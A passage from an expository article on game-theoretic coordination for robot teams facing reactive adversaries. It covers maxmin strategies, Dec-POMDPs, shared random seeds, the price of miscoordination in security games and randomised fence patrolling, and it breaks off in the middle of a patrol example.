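# Decentralised coordination for robot teams facing reactive adversaries

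## Robot teams, central planners and opponents that react

A multi-robot team is a group of robots that share one task, such as patrolling a building or tracking a moving vehicle. Under centralised planning, one planner uses all the team's information to choose a joint action, which consists of one action for each robot. Under decentralised execution, each robot chooses its own action during the task, using its own observations and any messages it receives. Many teams combine centralised planning with decentralised execution.

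Some tasks also have an opponent, such as an intruder trying to slip past the patrol. A reactive adversary is an opponent whose choice depends on the team's strategy, the moves it observes, or both. A team loses more by decentralising against such an opponent, because it has to be unpredictable and coordinated at once. An observer can predict robots that follow a fixed joint plan, but if each robot improvises at random, two of them may end up guarding the same door.

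*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes a mission in which an infantry platoon clears a building and leaves three to five small robots behind to keep it secure. A "chief robot" could split the mission into tasks ("patrol second floor"), assign them, collect reports and revise the plan. Alternatively, each robot could follow simple local rules, such as heading for the place that has gone longest without a visit. Young and Kott warn that an intelligent adversary could exploit such rules.

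### Why teams decentralise

Where a central planner is practical, it has the advantage of weighing the needs and abilities of all the robots together. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) compares three central planners with four decentralised methods for covering an area that the robots can see only in part. The central planners found solutions reliably and most of the decentralised methods did not, although careful design sometimes let a decentralised team cover the area with fewer robots. The task involved no opponent, which shows that decentralising can make finding a solution less reliable even without one.

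One problem with central planning is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each of n robots has k possible actions, the team has kⁿ joint actions. With five actions each (move in one of four directions, or stay put), two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have 9,765,625. If the ten robots choose separately, each compares five actions, for a total of fifty. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps planned, so four robots planning ten steps ahead have 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, sequences of joint actions.

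Practical planners avoid listing every combination of the robots' moves, but they still struggle as the number of combinations grows. In *Joint-Space Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Learned Decentralized Heuristics*, Xie, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2023) ran a standard central search that grows a tree of randomly sampled motions for the whole team. It failed in every instance with four robots. The same kind of search worked for up to 16 robots when they guided it with decentralised rules of thumb learned from data. The limit on team size therefore depends a good deal on the method.

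A central planner also has to communicate with every robot in time. Young and Kott point out that radio is highly unreliable in towns and mountains, and that robots on different floors may lose contact. A chief robot that plans for the team carries a heavy computing load, and its orders lag behind events, but a robot that meets a human figure in a corridor has to respond at once. In some designs, robots operate differently depending on the state of their connection. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), a robot under attack follows the joint plan while it stays connected. Once cut off, it tracks targets using only its onboard resources, and when contact returns, it shares what it has learned about danger zones.

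According to *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), central allocation concentrates communication, computation and decision authority at one node. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that a failure there can affect the whole team. The team can also fail while the node is still working. *DynaHMRC* (2026), which proposes a decentralised system built on language models, includes the log of a failed run by a centralised rival. The run hit its limit of 30 steps with a partial-success score of 0.333. It failed because the central planner had a wrong picture of the situation and the error spread to every robot, not because of any single bad action. DynaHMRC's designers selected this one run, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is.

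### Three meanings of "decentralised"

The word covers three separate things, and a team can have any one of them without the others.

It can refer to where the computing happens. Shorinwa, Halsted and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Optimization Methods for Multi-Robot Systems*, write the team's problem as a sum, with one cost function fᵢ for each robot. A base station could collect all the functions and find the best plan. Instead, each robot keeps its own copy xᵢ of the whole plan, and the team solves

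minimise Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), subject to xᵢ = xⱼ for every pair of robots in direct contact.

The robots repeat a short loop. In the simplest version, each one sends its copy of the plan to its neighbours, blends their copies into its own, and shifts the result in the direction that lowers its own cost. With a suitable algorithm, the copies converge. In convex problems (roughly, those where every downhill path leads to the lowest point), each robot ends up with the plan a central planner would have found. In other problems, the robots typically agree on a plan that no small change can improve. The method takes more rounds of calculation than a central computer needs, and some versions work poorly when the network changes.

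An auction can similarly produce an assignment, which matches robots to opponents or tasks. In Young and Kott's example, two robots meet in a stairwell that one of them must patrol. One estimates its cost at 15.3 and the other at 12.7, so the second takes the job. Decentralising the computation in these ways need not give an opponent an advantage, since the resulting plan can be the same as the central one.

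"Decentralised" can also refer to what each robot knows when it acts. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time that they could spend pushing, so between messages each robot relies on its own sensors. A single planner may still have written both robots' instructions in advance. The machine learning version of this arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information available, including the true state of the world and the other robots' policies. Afterwards, each robot runs its own policy on local observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea back to work on team decisions in the 1950s. Acting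 on local observations can make the team perform worse, because a robot cannot compute in advance what its teammate will be seeing at a given moment.

The remaining meaning concerns how the robots draw random numbers. A team needs these to be unpredictable, and its robots can draw them together or separately. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) uses the terms common and private randomness. Under independent strategies, each robot draws independently of its teammates. Under a correlated strategy, the draw is over joint actions, so one robot's move depends on another's. Robots can correlate their moves without a commander or a radio by loading a shared random seed before setting out. This is a starting number from which every onboard computer generates the same random-looking sequence. Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014) mention this method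 in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* as a way to make patrol robots turn round at the same moment.

### One robot and two doors

One robot is enough to show why random numbers help. Suppose it guards a building with two doors, and each night an intruder tries one of them. At the narrow door, the robot always stops the intruder if it is there. At the wide door it stops only half of all attempts. An intruder who picks the unguarded door gets in. These are the robot's chances of stopping the intruder:

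| | Intruder tries the narrow door | Intruder tries the wide door |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at the narrow door | 1 | 0 |
| Robot at the wide door | 0 | 1/2 |

The intruder loses whatever the robot gains, so this is a zero-sum game. A best response is the opponent's most damaging choice against a given strategy. If the robot always guards the narrow door, the intruder's best response is to try the wide one, and the robot never stops anyone. Always guarding the wide door fails in the same way.

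A mixed strategy is a rule that picks actions at random with set probabilities. Let the robot guard the narrow door with probability p and the wide door with probability 1 − p. It stops an intruder at the narrow door with probability p, and one at the wide door with probability (1 − p)/2. An intruder who knows p will go where the chance of capture is smaller, so the robot should make the smaller number as large as possible:

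max over p of min { p, (1 − p)/2 }.

As p rises, the first number goes up and the second goes down. The best choice is p = 1/3, where the two are equal. The robot then stops a third of all attempts, whichever door the intruder tries. It spends two nights in three at the door it guards less well, because the intruder would otherwise have a better chance there.

That guaranteed third is the maxmin value of the game, the most a team can guarantee itself when the opponent plays its best response. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* describes the method for finding it as equalising payoffs. *Maxmin Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, applies the method to a penalty kick in which the kicker's chance of scoring runs from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on where the kicker shoots and the goalkeeper dives. Shooting left half the time guarantees the kicker a 0.75 chance of scoring.

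The intruder can do the same calculation. If it tries the narrow door one night in three, the robot's chance of success is a third at either door, since 1/3 × 1 and 2/3 × 1/2 are equal. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations give the same value in every finite zero-sum game between two players. A team of robots counts as one such player if it can randomise over its joint actions. If the robots randomise independently, the value the team can guarantee may be lower.

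### What the opponent knows

A third is the right target only against an opponent who knows the robot's rule, and some opponents know much less. One of the intruders tested in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) attacks a random place at a random time. *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* (Agmon, Sadov and colleagues, 2008) uses the term "zero-knowledge opponent" for an intruder who has no information and so picks a spot at random. An opponent with a fixed habit, such as always trying the same door, also belongs in this group.

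An opponent who knows the robots' strategy knows the rule and its probabilities, but not the outcome of the current random draw, and best-responds to the rule. A stronger opponent also sees the robots' moves as they happen. The full-knowledge adversary of Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus is of this type, since it knows both the patrol algorithm and the robots' current positions. Ward and colleagues use the same label for an even stronger intruder who can foresee the robots' random choices. They acknowledge that this is impossible in reality and use it as a theoretical baseline.

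A learning opponent has to work out the robots' rule by watching them. Ward and colleagues built one as a neural network that starts each scenario untrained. It records the robots' positions and the time since each location was last visited, waits to see whether an attack launched at that moment would have succeeded, and trains on the result. Because it has limited time and only one attempt, it must balance the risk of attacking too early, with little evidence, against the risk of running out of time.

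Ward and colleagues also test a simpler intruder that falls between these types. It attacks the first place it sees a robot leave, as soon as the robot leaves. It always reacts in the same way and has no information about the strategy behind the robot's move.

In the two-door game, the robot's chance of stopping each opponent is as follows.

| Intruder | Robot always at the narrow door | Robot at the narrow door with probability 1/3 |
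|---|---|---|
| Always tries the narrow door | 1 | 1/3 |
| Tosses a coin to pick a door | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Knows the robot's rule | 0 | 1/3 |
| Knows the rule and sees where the robot is | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with coin tosses and learns by watching | 1/2, falling to 0 | 1/3 |

The learner gains nothing against the maxmin strategy, no matter how long it watches, because both doors offer the same odds. But against the coin-tosser, the maxmin strategy stops only a third of attempts, while a robot that never left the narrow door would stop half. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues make the general point that the right patrol algorithm depends critically on what the adversary knows.

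The zero in the right-hand column has a different cause. Randomness can hide only the robot's future moves, and in this game the robot does not move again after the intruder has chosen. If forcing a door took long enough for the robot to make another random move, the watching intruder would again have to choose without knowing where the robot would go.

### The Dec-POMDP

Real tasks last for many moves, and teammates see different things along the way. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, a name that comes from Bernstein and colleagues. Amato writes it as a tuple, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, whose parts are:

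- I, the set of agents, here the robots;
- S, the possible states of the world, with a probability for each starting state;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to robot i;
- T, the probability that a given joint action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- R, the reward, a single number that the whole team receives for a joint action in a state;
- Oᵢ, the observations that robot i might receive;
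- O, the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state;
- H, the horizon, or number of steps;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

For the two robots and the box, the state would include the positions of the box and both robots. Each robot would observe only what its own sensors detect, and both would earn the same reward when the box moved the right way.

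A solution is a joint policy, one local policy for each robot. A local policy πᵢ maps the robot's own history hᵢ of actions and observations to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. When the policies are random, the robots choose independently given their histories, so the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities, π(a | h) = ∏ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). In an ordinary Dec-POMDP, this independence doesn't lower the best achievable performance because, as Amato notes, there is always an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. However, Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is much harder than solving for a policy under central control.

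Randomness is unnecessary only if T stays fixed. T gives the next state from the current state and the joint action, whatever policy produced that action. An opponent with fixed behaviour can therefore be modelled as part of T. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Policy Switching for Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems* (Hoang, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) does this when it treats a single tactic of the opposing robots as a stationary environment. An intruder who reacts to visible moves by a fixed rule can also be included in T, if the state records whatever the intruder has seen.

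A fixed T cannot represent an opponent who studies the team's policy and picks the most damaging reply, because the reply, and therefore T, changes with the policy. The model has to include the opponent as a player, as in the games between teams in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021), where teammates may hold different information but can agree on their strategies beforehand. Randomising can then help the team again, as it did at the two doors, and it matters whether the robots draw their random numbers jointly or independently.

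An analysis of any contest between a robot team and an opponent should establish what the team plans together, what each robot decides alone, and how the opponent reacts. These answers also determine the right comparison for measuring what the team loses by decentralising. The loss is the gap between what the team achieves and what a single planner would achieve against the same opponent if it had all the team's information and could randomise the robots' actions jointly.

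## Two guards and three targets: the cost of choosing separately

A game with two guards and three targets shows what a team loses when its members randomise separately. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013), the source of the example, was written with places such as the port of New York in mind, where the US Coast Guard and several police departments schedule their boat patrols independently. The guards could equally be robots.

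The targets are t1, t2 and t3. Guard 1 can stand at t1 or t2, and guard 2 can stand at t2 or t3, so only t2 is within reach of both. An attacker strikes one target, and the team scores 1 if at least one guard is there and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the guards' strategy but not their actual positions, so it strikes the target with the lowest cover, meaning the lowest probability of having a guard.

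### Drawing together and drawing apart

Two guards can protect at most two targets at once. The probabilities that each of the three targets is guarded therefore add up to at most 2, so the target least likely to be guarded has a probability of at most 2/3. A central planner reaches this limit by choosing with equal probability among the pairs {t1, t2}, {t1, t3} and {t2, t3}. Each target belongs to two of the three pairs, so it is guarded with probability 2/3.

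Now let each guard make its own draw. Guard 1 goes to t1 with probability p and otherwise to t2, and guard 2 goes to t3 with probability p and otherwise to t2. Targets t1 and t3 each have cover p. Target t2 is empty only when both guards are elsewhere, which happens with probability p², so its cover is 1 − p². As with the two doors, the best choice makes the weakest targets equal:

p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

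Unequal probabilities cannot improve on this. For t1 and t3 each to be covered with probability at least w, each guard must be away from t2 with probability at least w. Then t2 is covered with probability at most 1 − w². This must also be at least w, so w cannot exceed 0.618.

| Where the guards stand | Joint draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| t1 and t2 | 1/3 | 0.236 |
| t1 and t3 | 1/3 | 0.382 |
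| t2 and t3 | 1/3 | 0.236 |
| Both at t2 | 0 | 0.146 |
| **Cover of the weakest target** | **0.667** | **0.618** |

Choosing separately reduces coverage only on nights when both guards turn up at t2, which happens with probability 0.146. The guards therefore protect 2 − 0.146 = 1.854 targets on average, or 0.618 per target.

The guards cannot avoid the loss by copying the planner's frequencies. Under the joint draw, guard 1 is at t1 and guard 2 is at t3 two nights in three each. If they keep those frequencies but draw separately, they leave t2 empty on 4/9 of nights, so its cover falls to 5/9 (about 0.556). They do better by visiting t2 more often, even though they are then both there more often.

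### Why a fixed attacker is easier to face

The next table shows how four plans score against three attackers.

| Team's plan | Attacker picks a target at random | Attacker always tries t2 | Attacker best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always t1 and t3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always t1 and t2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate draws | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Joint draw | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Against an attacker whose probabilities are fixed, as in an ordinary Dec-POMDP, some deterministic joint plan is always optimal. A random strategy's score is a weighted average of the scores of the joint actions it uses, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A planner can find the best joint action in advance and give each robot its part. The robots can then act separately, without random numbers or radio, and lose nothing. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, rely on the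 same fact when they let the team that moves last respond deterministically.

The robots must agree on which plan to follow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that treating a team as a single decision-maker hides the question of which equally good joint action each member will pick. Against the random attacker, all three pairs of targets are equally good. If guard 1 settles on {t2, t3} while guard 2 settles on {t1, t2}, both go to t2, and the team stops one attack in three.

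Every deterministic plan leaves some target empty every night, and a reactive attacker can exploit this, so the team has to randomise. The best randomisation uses all three pairs of targets and never puts both guards at t2. Guards who draw separately cannot achieve this, because if each sometimes goes to t2 without knowing the other's draw, they will sometimes both be there.

The order in which the two sides commit therefore matters, although by von Neumann's theorem it does not when one player faces another. If the attacker commits first, its best strategy is to choose each target with probability 1/3, and the guards stop 2/3 of attacks by covering any two targets. If the guards commit first and draw their targets separately, they can guarantee stopping only a fraction 0.618 of attacks. Schulman and Vazirani call this difference the duality gap.

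Reactive opponents cause the same trouble for teams that have to learn as they go. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, studies players who repeatedly choose among options and earn nothing when two of them pick the same one. The players have no direct communication channel and no shared random seed. Gan proves that when the adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, the players can keep their total shortfall against the best fixed joint choice growing only with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. They collide on purpose to signal to each other and agree on a random schedule. For an adversary who adapts to the players' moves, Gan cites an earlier proof that no strategy without shared randomness can keep the shortfall from growing in proportion to the number of rounds,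 even with two players and three options.

### Sharing a seed, and losing it

A shared random seed gives the guards the planner's 2/3 without a planner on duty. Along with the seed, both robots carry the same table:

| Shared random number | Guard 1 goes to | Guard 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1 | t2 |
| 2 | t1 | t3 |
| 3 | t2 | t3 |

Each night, the seed gives both robots the same number, and each goes to the target in its own column. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes this as a set of sealed envelopes, each holding one deterministic plan for the whole team. The teammates pick an envelope at random just before play. They can do this without talking if they seed their random number generators from a shared signal such as a common clock. An attacker can also read a clock, so the method for turning the time into a random number must stay secret.

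Robots that act on their own sensors can also use a shared seed. In one version of the method in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), each robot's policy takes as input the robot's own observation, a signal that all the robots reconstruct from the seed, and private random noise.

According to *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, common randomness unrelated to the environment, such as a seed, brings no gain if the game already has a saddle point without it. A saddle point is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, so it does not matter which side commits first. The guards gain from a seed because their game has no saddle point when they draw separately.

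An attacker who learns the seed and the table knows which target will be empty, and the guards' score falls from 2/3 to 0. Separate draws would still stop 0.618 of attacks. Suppose the attacker has the seed with probability ε and otherwise knows only the probabilities. The seeded guards then guarantee (1 − ε) × 2/3, so separate draws are better once ε exceeds about 7%.

An attacker who captures either robot and extracts the shared seed can predict both. If the guards draw separately, an attacker who can read only guard 1's draws can strike t1 unopposed whenever guard 1 is at t2. On the other nights, its best target is t2, where guard 2 is present with probability 0.382. The guards still stop 0.618 × 0.382, or about 24%, of attacks.

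Leaks may also be partial. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) prove in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* that if a player takes all its randomness from a source the opponent can partly observe, its guarantee over a long series of rounds depends only on how many bits of randomness per round stay hidden. Choosing evenly among three pairs uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits a night. If only one bit a night stays hidden, their formula gives the guards a guarantee of 1/2, which they can achieve by tossing a shared coin to choose between {t1, t2} and {t2, t3}.

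Valizadeh and Gohari also show how a team can build up shared randomness during a task. In this model, the teammates see one another's moves exactly, while the opponent sees them only through noise. The teammates randomise privately at first, then extract random bits from their common record of past moves. These bits are almost independent of what the opponent saw, so the team can use them to coordinate later moves.

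### How much separate draws can cost

Jiang and colleagues define the price of miscoordination as the largest ratio, over a class of games, between what the guards can guarantee with joint draws and with separate draws. In the three-target game, the ratio is 0.667/0.618, or about 1.08. They prove that the ratio never exceeds e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, in games where all targets are equally valuable.

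The proof uses the copying recipe that fell short above. Start from the best joint strategy and arrange it so that two guards never stand at the same target, since the second one adds nothing. If guard i is at a given target with probability cᵢ, the target's cover is the sum S = Σ cᵢ. Now let each guard keep its own frequencies but draw alone. The target is empty only if every guard is elsewhere, so its cover becomes

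1 − ∏ (1 − cᵢ) ≥ 1 − e^(−S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) S.

The first inequality holds because 1 − c is never more than e^(−c), and the second because S lies between 0 and 1. Every target keeps at least 63% of its cover, and the best separate strategy does at least as well as this one.

Longer rows of targets give a lower bound on the loss from choosing separately. Let d guards protect d + 1 targets, with guard i able to reach targets i and i + 1. A planner can leave one target empty at random each night, which gives every target a cover of 1 − 1/(d + 1). If the guards draw separately, the weakest target has a cover below 3/4. To see why, suppose every target had a cover of at least 3/4. Only guard 1 can reach t1, so it must be there at least half the time and at t2 at most half the time. Guard 2 must then be at t2 at least half the time, since otherwise the cover of t2 would be less than 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4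 = 3/4. Repeating this argument along the row shows that the last guard is at the last target at most half the time. No other guard can reach that target, so its cover is at most 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

| Guards | Targets | Joint draws | Separate draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.909 | 0.735 | 1.24 |
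| Limit as the row grows | | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

For equally valuable targets, the price of miscoordination therefore lies between 4/3 and about 1.58.

The loss from choosing separately has no upper limit when targets differ in value. Suppose that, among the three targets, an attack on t2 is a disaster for the guards whether or not anyone is there, while the attacker finds an unguarded t2 extremely tempting. The guards have to keep t2 covered practically every night to deter an attack. At t1 or t3, they score x if a guard is present and 1 if not, where x is large. With joint draws, they take turns standing at t2 while the other protects t1 or t3, so each of those targets has a guard half the time and the team scores (1 + x)/2. With separate draws, they cannot take turns without sometimes leaving t2 empty, so one guard has to stay there permanently. The other can protect only its own outer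 target, so the attacker strikes the remaining one and the team scores 1. The ratio of the two scores, (1 + x)/2, grows without limit as x does.

### Planning one guard after another

Even when the guards draw separately, they have to choose their probabilities together. Guards can also plan in sequence, each optimising the team's score given the strategies of those before it and ignoring those after it. Jiang and colleagues study this case too, and call the loss relative to the best joint strategy the price of sequential commitment.

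Their example has two groups of k equally valuable targets. Guard 1 can protect either all of group 1 or any single target in group 2, and guard 2 can protect either all of group 2 or any single target in group 1. If they plan together, each protects its own group and every target is always guarded. But if guard 1 plans as if it were alone, it sees that staying with group 1 would leave group 2 open to attack. It therefore chooses each of its k + 1 options with equal probability, which protects each target with probability 1/(k + 1). Guard 2 then does the same. Each target is now guarded with probability at most 2/(k + 1), which is lower than under joint planning by a factor of at least (k + 1)/2. With nine targets in each group, the probability is below 1/5 instead of 1.

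The best plan in this game is deterministic, so guards who had planned together would lose nothing by drawing their moves separately. The loss comes from the strategies themselves, so it would remain even if guard 2 could use a shared seed to correlate its moves with guard 1's. Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of targets one guard can protect at once, provided that every guard can reach every target and the targets are equally valuable.

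For a more realistic test, they simulated two patrol boats on a map of the port of Boston. Each boat left its own base, spent two units of time checking each target it visited, and had to return within a time limit. They ran each setting with 100 random sets of target values, and the table gives the highest average ratios over the time limits they tried.

| Target values | Separate draws, planned together | Planned in sequence, worst order |
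|---|---|---|
| Similar across targets | 1.038 | 1.749 |
| Shared targets far more tempting to the attacker | 1.434 | 3.347 |

When the targets had similar values, separate draws lowered the score by less than 4%, but planning in the worst order lowered it by 43%. In the second row, the losses were about 30% and 70%. Jiang and colleagues modelled that row's values on their own worst case, so these losses show what can happen in an unfavourable port, not what is typical. The losses were largest at intermediate time limits, because the two boats' patrols hardly overlap when time is short. With plenty of time, a joint plan already protects everything, so extra hours help only the uncoordinated boats.

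Jiang and colleagues assume that all the guards want the same thing, an assumption they call optimistic. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, examines teammates whose interests differ. In one example, the best plan for the team gives each of two teammates a payoff of 6. Either could get 7 by departing from the plan alone, but if both depart, each gets 0. A single owner can program its robots to share one objective, but separate agencies with their own fleets may not agree on one.

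### When both robots must be at the same door

When two guards choose the same target, one guard is wasted but the target is still protected. In other tasks, the team fails completely if its members choose differently. Suppose a building has m doors, an intruder picks one, and two robots can stop the intruder only if both are there. If the robots agree on a door at random, they succeed with probability 1/m. If each chooses separately, their best strategy is to pick every door with equal probability, which succeeds with probability 1/m². With ten doors, choosing separately lowers their chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

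The best guarantee available with separate draws has a standard name. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members have identical payoffs, face a single adversary and cannot correlate their moves. If robot i uses mixed strategy xᵢ, and u is the team's score when the robots play a₁, …, a_r and the opponent plays b, a team-maxmin strategy solves

max over x₁, …, x_r of min over b of Σ u(a₁, …, a_r, b) · x₁(a₁) ⋯ x_r(a_r),

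where the sum runs over the robots' joint actions. Together with a suitable strategy for the opponent, this forms a team-maxmin equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

Other Nash equilibria can be far worse. Suppose there are two doors, both robots always stand at door B, and the intruder always tries door A. The team never stops the intruder, but neither robot can help by moving to door A alone, so both stay where they are. The team-maxmin strategy, with each robot tossing its own coin, stops a quarter of attempts. Farina analyses the same game with pennies in place of doors and shows that the order of commitment matters here too, since the team guarantees 1/4 if it commits first and 1/2 if the intruder does.

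In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) define the price of uncorrelation as the ratio between the team's guarantee with joint draws and its guarantee with separate ones. They generalise the door game to n − 1 teammates and one adversary, who each have m actions. The team scores only if all n players pick the same action. It can guarantee 1/m with joint draws and 1/mⁿ⁻¹ with separate ones, so the ratio is mⁿ⁻². With two robots and ten doors the ratio is 10, and a third robot raises it to 100.

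They also prove that the ratio cannot be larger. In their proof, one robot copies its own action frequencies from the best joint strategy, and every other robot chooses evenly among the actions it sometimes takes in that strategy. Each joint action in the original strategy then occurs at least 1/mⁿ⁻² as often as it did originally. Since scores are never negative in their model, the team keeps at least that fraction of its guarantee.

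The result could be worse if every robot copied its frequencies from the coordinated plan but chose independently, as in the proof for identical targets. Schulman and Vazirani show that this method gives no general bound. Suppose the plan has two robots use a joint action one night in a hundred, and neither robot uses its part at any other time. If they chose independently, the joint action would come up one night in ten thousand.

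### Typical games and shared routes

The worst case is a poor guide to the loss in ordinary games. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, 100 for each combination of team size and number of actions. With two teammates and an adversary, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions rose to 150. It increased with team size but stayed close to 1 even with four teammates. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because the solver could not always find the best separate strategy. In one family of games, based on price competition between firms, the loss instead seemed to grow with the number of actions.

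Random payoffs probably make separate draws look better than they are. A mismatched pair of actions often scores reasonably well in a random table, whereas a robot task may have been designed so that only matching actions work. Checking what the team still gets when its members fail to match helps to judge how much it would lose through separate draws in a particular task.

*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a case in which a mismatch causes only a limited loss. A team of r agents travels across a road network while interceptors add a cost α to the road segments they choose. Each segment's cost counts once for the team, however many agents use it, so the agents want to travel together on a route the interceptors cannot predict.

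Suppose there are m separate routes, each with a basic cost of 1, and one interceptor. If the agents choose a route together at random, their expected cost is 1 + α/m. If they choose separately, they spread over several routes, and the cost is multiplied by the expected number of different routes in use:

m (1 − (1 − 1/m)ʳ).

With three agents and four routes, the ratio is about 2.3. The worst possible ratio for three agents with four actions each is 4² = 16. Orzech and Rinard prove that in any network the ratio is at most the number of agents or the size of the smallest cut, whichever is lower. The size of the smallest cut is the least number of segments whose removal would separate the start from the destination. The same bound holds if the team cares about the time its slowest member takes. The loss stays small because an interceptor can only delay the agents, whereas a single mismatch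 at the doors stopped them.

### Why separate draws are hard to optimise

With joint draws, the planner chooses a probability for each joint action, and the score against each attack is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The problem is therefore a linear program, which computers solve efficiently for a given payoff table, although the table grows exponentially with the number of robots. Separate draws involve far fewer unknowns, because each robot needs a probability only for each of its own actions. But the score then contains products of these probabilities, and the problem is no longer convex.

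In the two-door game, robots that draw separately can play "both at A" or "both at B", but not an even mixture of the two, because that needs a shared coin. If each robot instead goes to door A with probability 1/2, the team's guarantee is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the mixture. Improving one robot's strategy at a time can also get stuck. If both robots start at door B, changing only one robot's strategy can't raise the team's guarantee above zero. Basilico and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can end with nothing when it starts from a deterministic plan. With many random starting points, however, it came very close to the best known solutions for two teammates.

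The value of the three-target game, about 0.618, is irrational, whereas a linear program with whole-number data always has a rational solution. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) uses the same game in a different form to show that such values can be irrational.

They also prove that approximating the value of a game between two teammates and an opponent is NP-hard when the required error shrinks as the game grows, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For a fixed error, they give a slower method that searches through strategies in which each robot chooses evenly from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. Basilico and colleagues calculate that this search needs more than 2⁸⁷ steps for two robots with ten actions each and an error of 0.1. The problem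 is easier if the opponent has few actions. Hansen and colleagues show that, when the number of players and the number of opponent's actions are fixed, a computer can approximate the value to high precision in polynomial time.

General-purpose solvers can handle small cases. With a limit of one hour per game, Basilico and colleagues found the best separate strategies for nearly all their random games with two teammates and up to 15 actions each. For some larger tasks, a computer cannot even store the payoff table. *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games* (2020) gives the example of a fully connected network with 20 nodes, where the adversary has too many possible paths.

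Finding a Nash equilibrium is not easy, even if any equilibrium will do. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the difficulty depends on the number of players on each side. With one player on each side, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. With a team against a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. When both sides have two or more members who choose separately, the problem is complete for the larger class PPAD, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in games without teams.

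## Patrol robots watched by an intruder

A patrol goes on for hours, so an intruder can study it before choosing where and when to break in. Agmon and colleagues, who proposed the full-knowledge adversary, give the example of four robots patrolling a 100-metre loop of fence at one metre per second. If the robots space themselves evenly and never turn round, a robot passes each point every 25 seconds, and no other plan visits the least-visited point more often. But an intruder who needs only 20 seconds to get through can always avoid being caught by starting just after a robot has passed.

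Random movement can help, but a patrol robot has less freedom than the guards in the three-target game, who could take any of their positions on any night. A robot can surprise an intruder only at places it can reach before the intruder gets through.

### A random rule for turning back

Agmon and colleagues divide the loop into segments that each take a robot one time step to cross. Neighbouring robots have d empty segments between them, and all the robots start facing the same way. The intruder needs t steps to get through and stays in one segment throughout. A robot detects the intruder if it enters that segment during those steps. The intruder knows everything except the robots' future random draws.

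The rule is the same at every step. With probability p the robots move one segment ahead, and with probability 1 − p they turn round, which takes up the whole step. The probability of penetration detection at segment i, written ppdᵢ, is the chance that a robot enters that segment within t steps, given where the robots are now. The intruder will choose the segment where this is lowest, so the robots should choose p to solve

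max over p of min over i of ppdᵢ(p).

Random turning is useful only when t is at least (d + 1)/2 and less than d. If t is at least d, robots that never turn catch every intruder. If t is below (d + 1)/2, at least one segment is too far from both neighbouring robots for either to reach in time, so the intruder always gets in.

In a small case, d = 3 and t = 2. The empty segments are numbered 1, 2 and 3. One robot is about to enter segment 1, and the other is moving away from segment 3.

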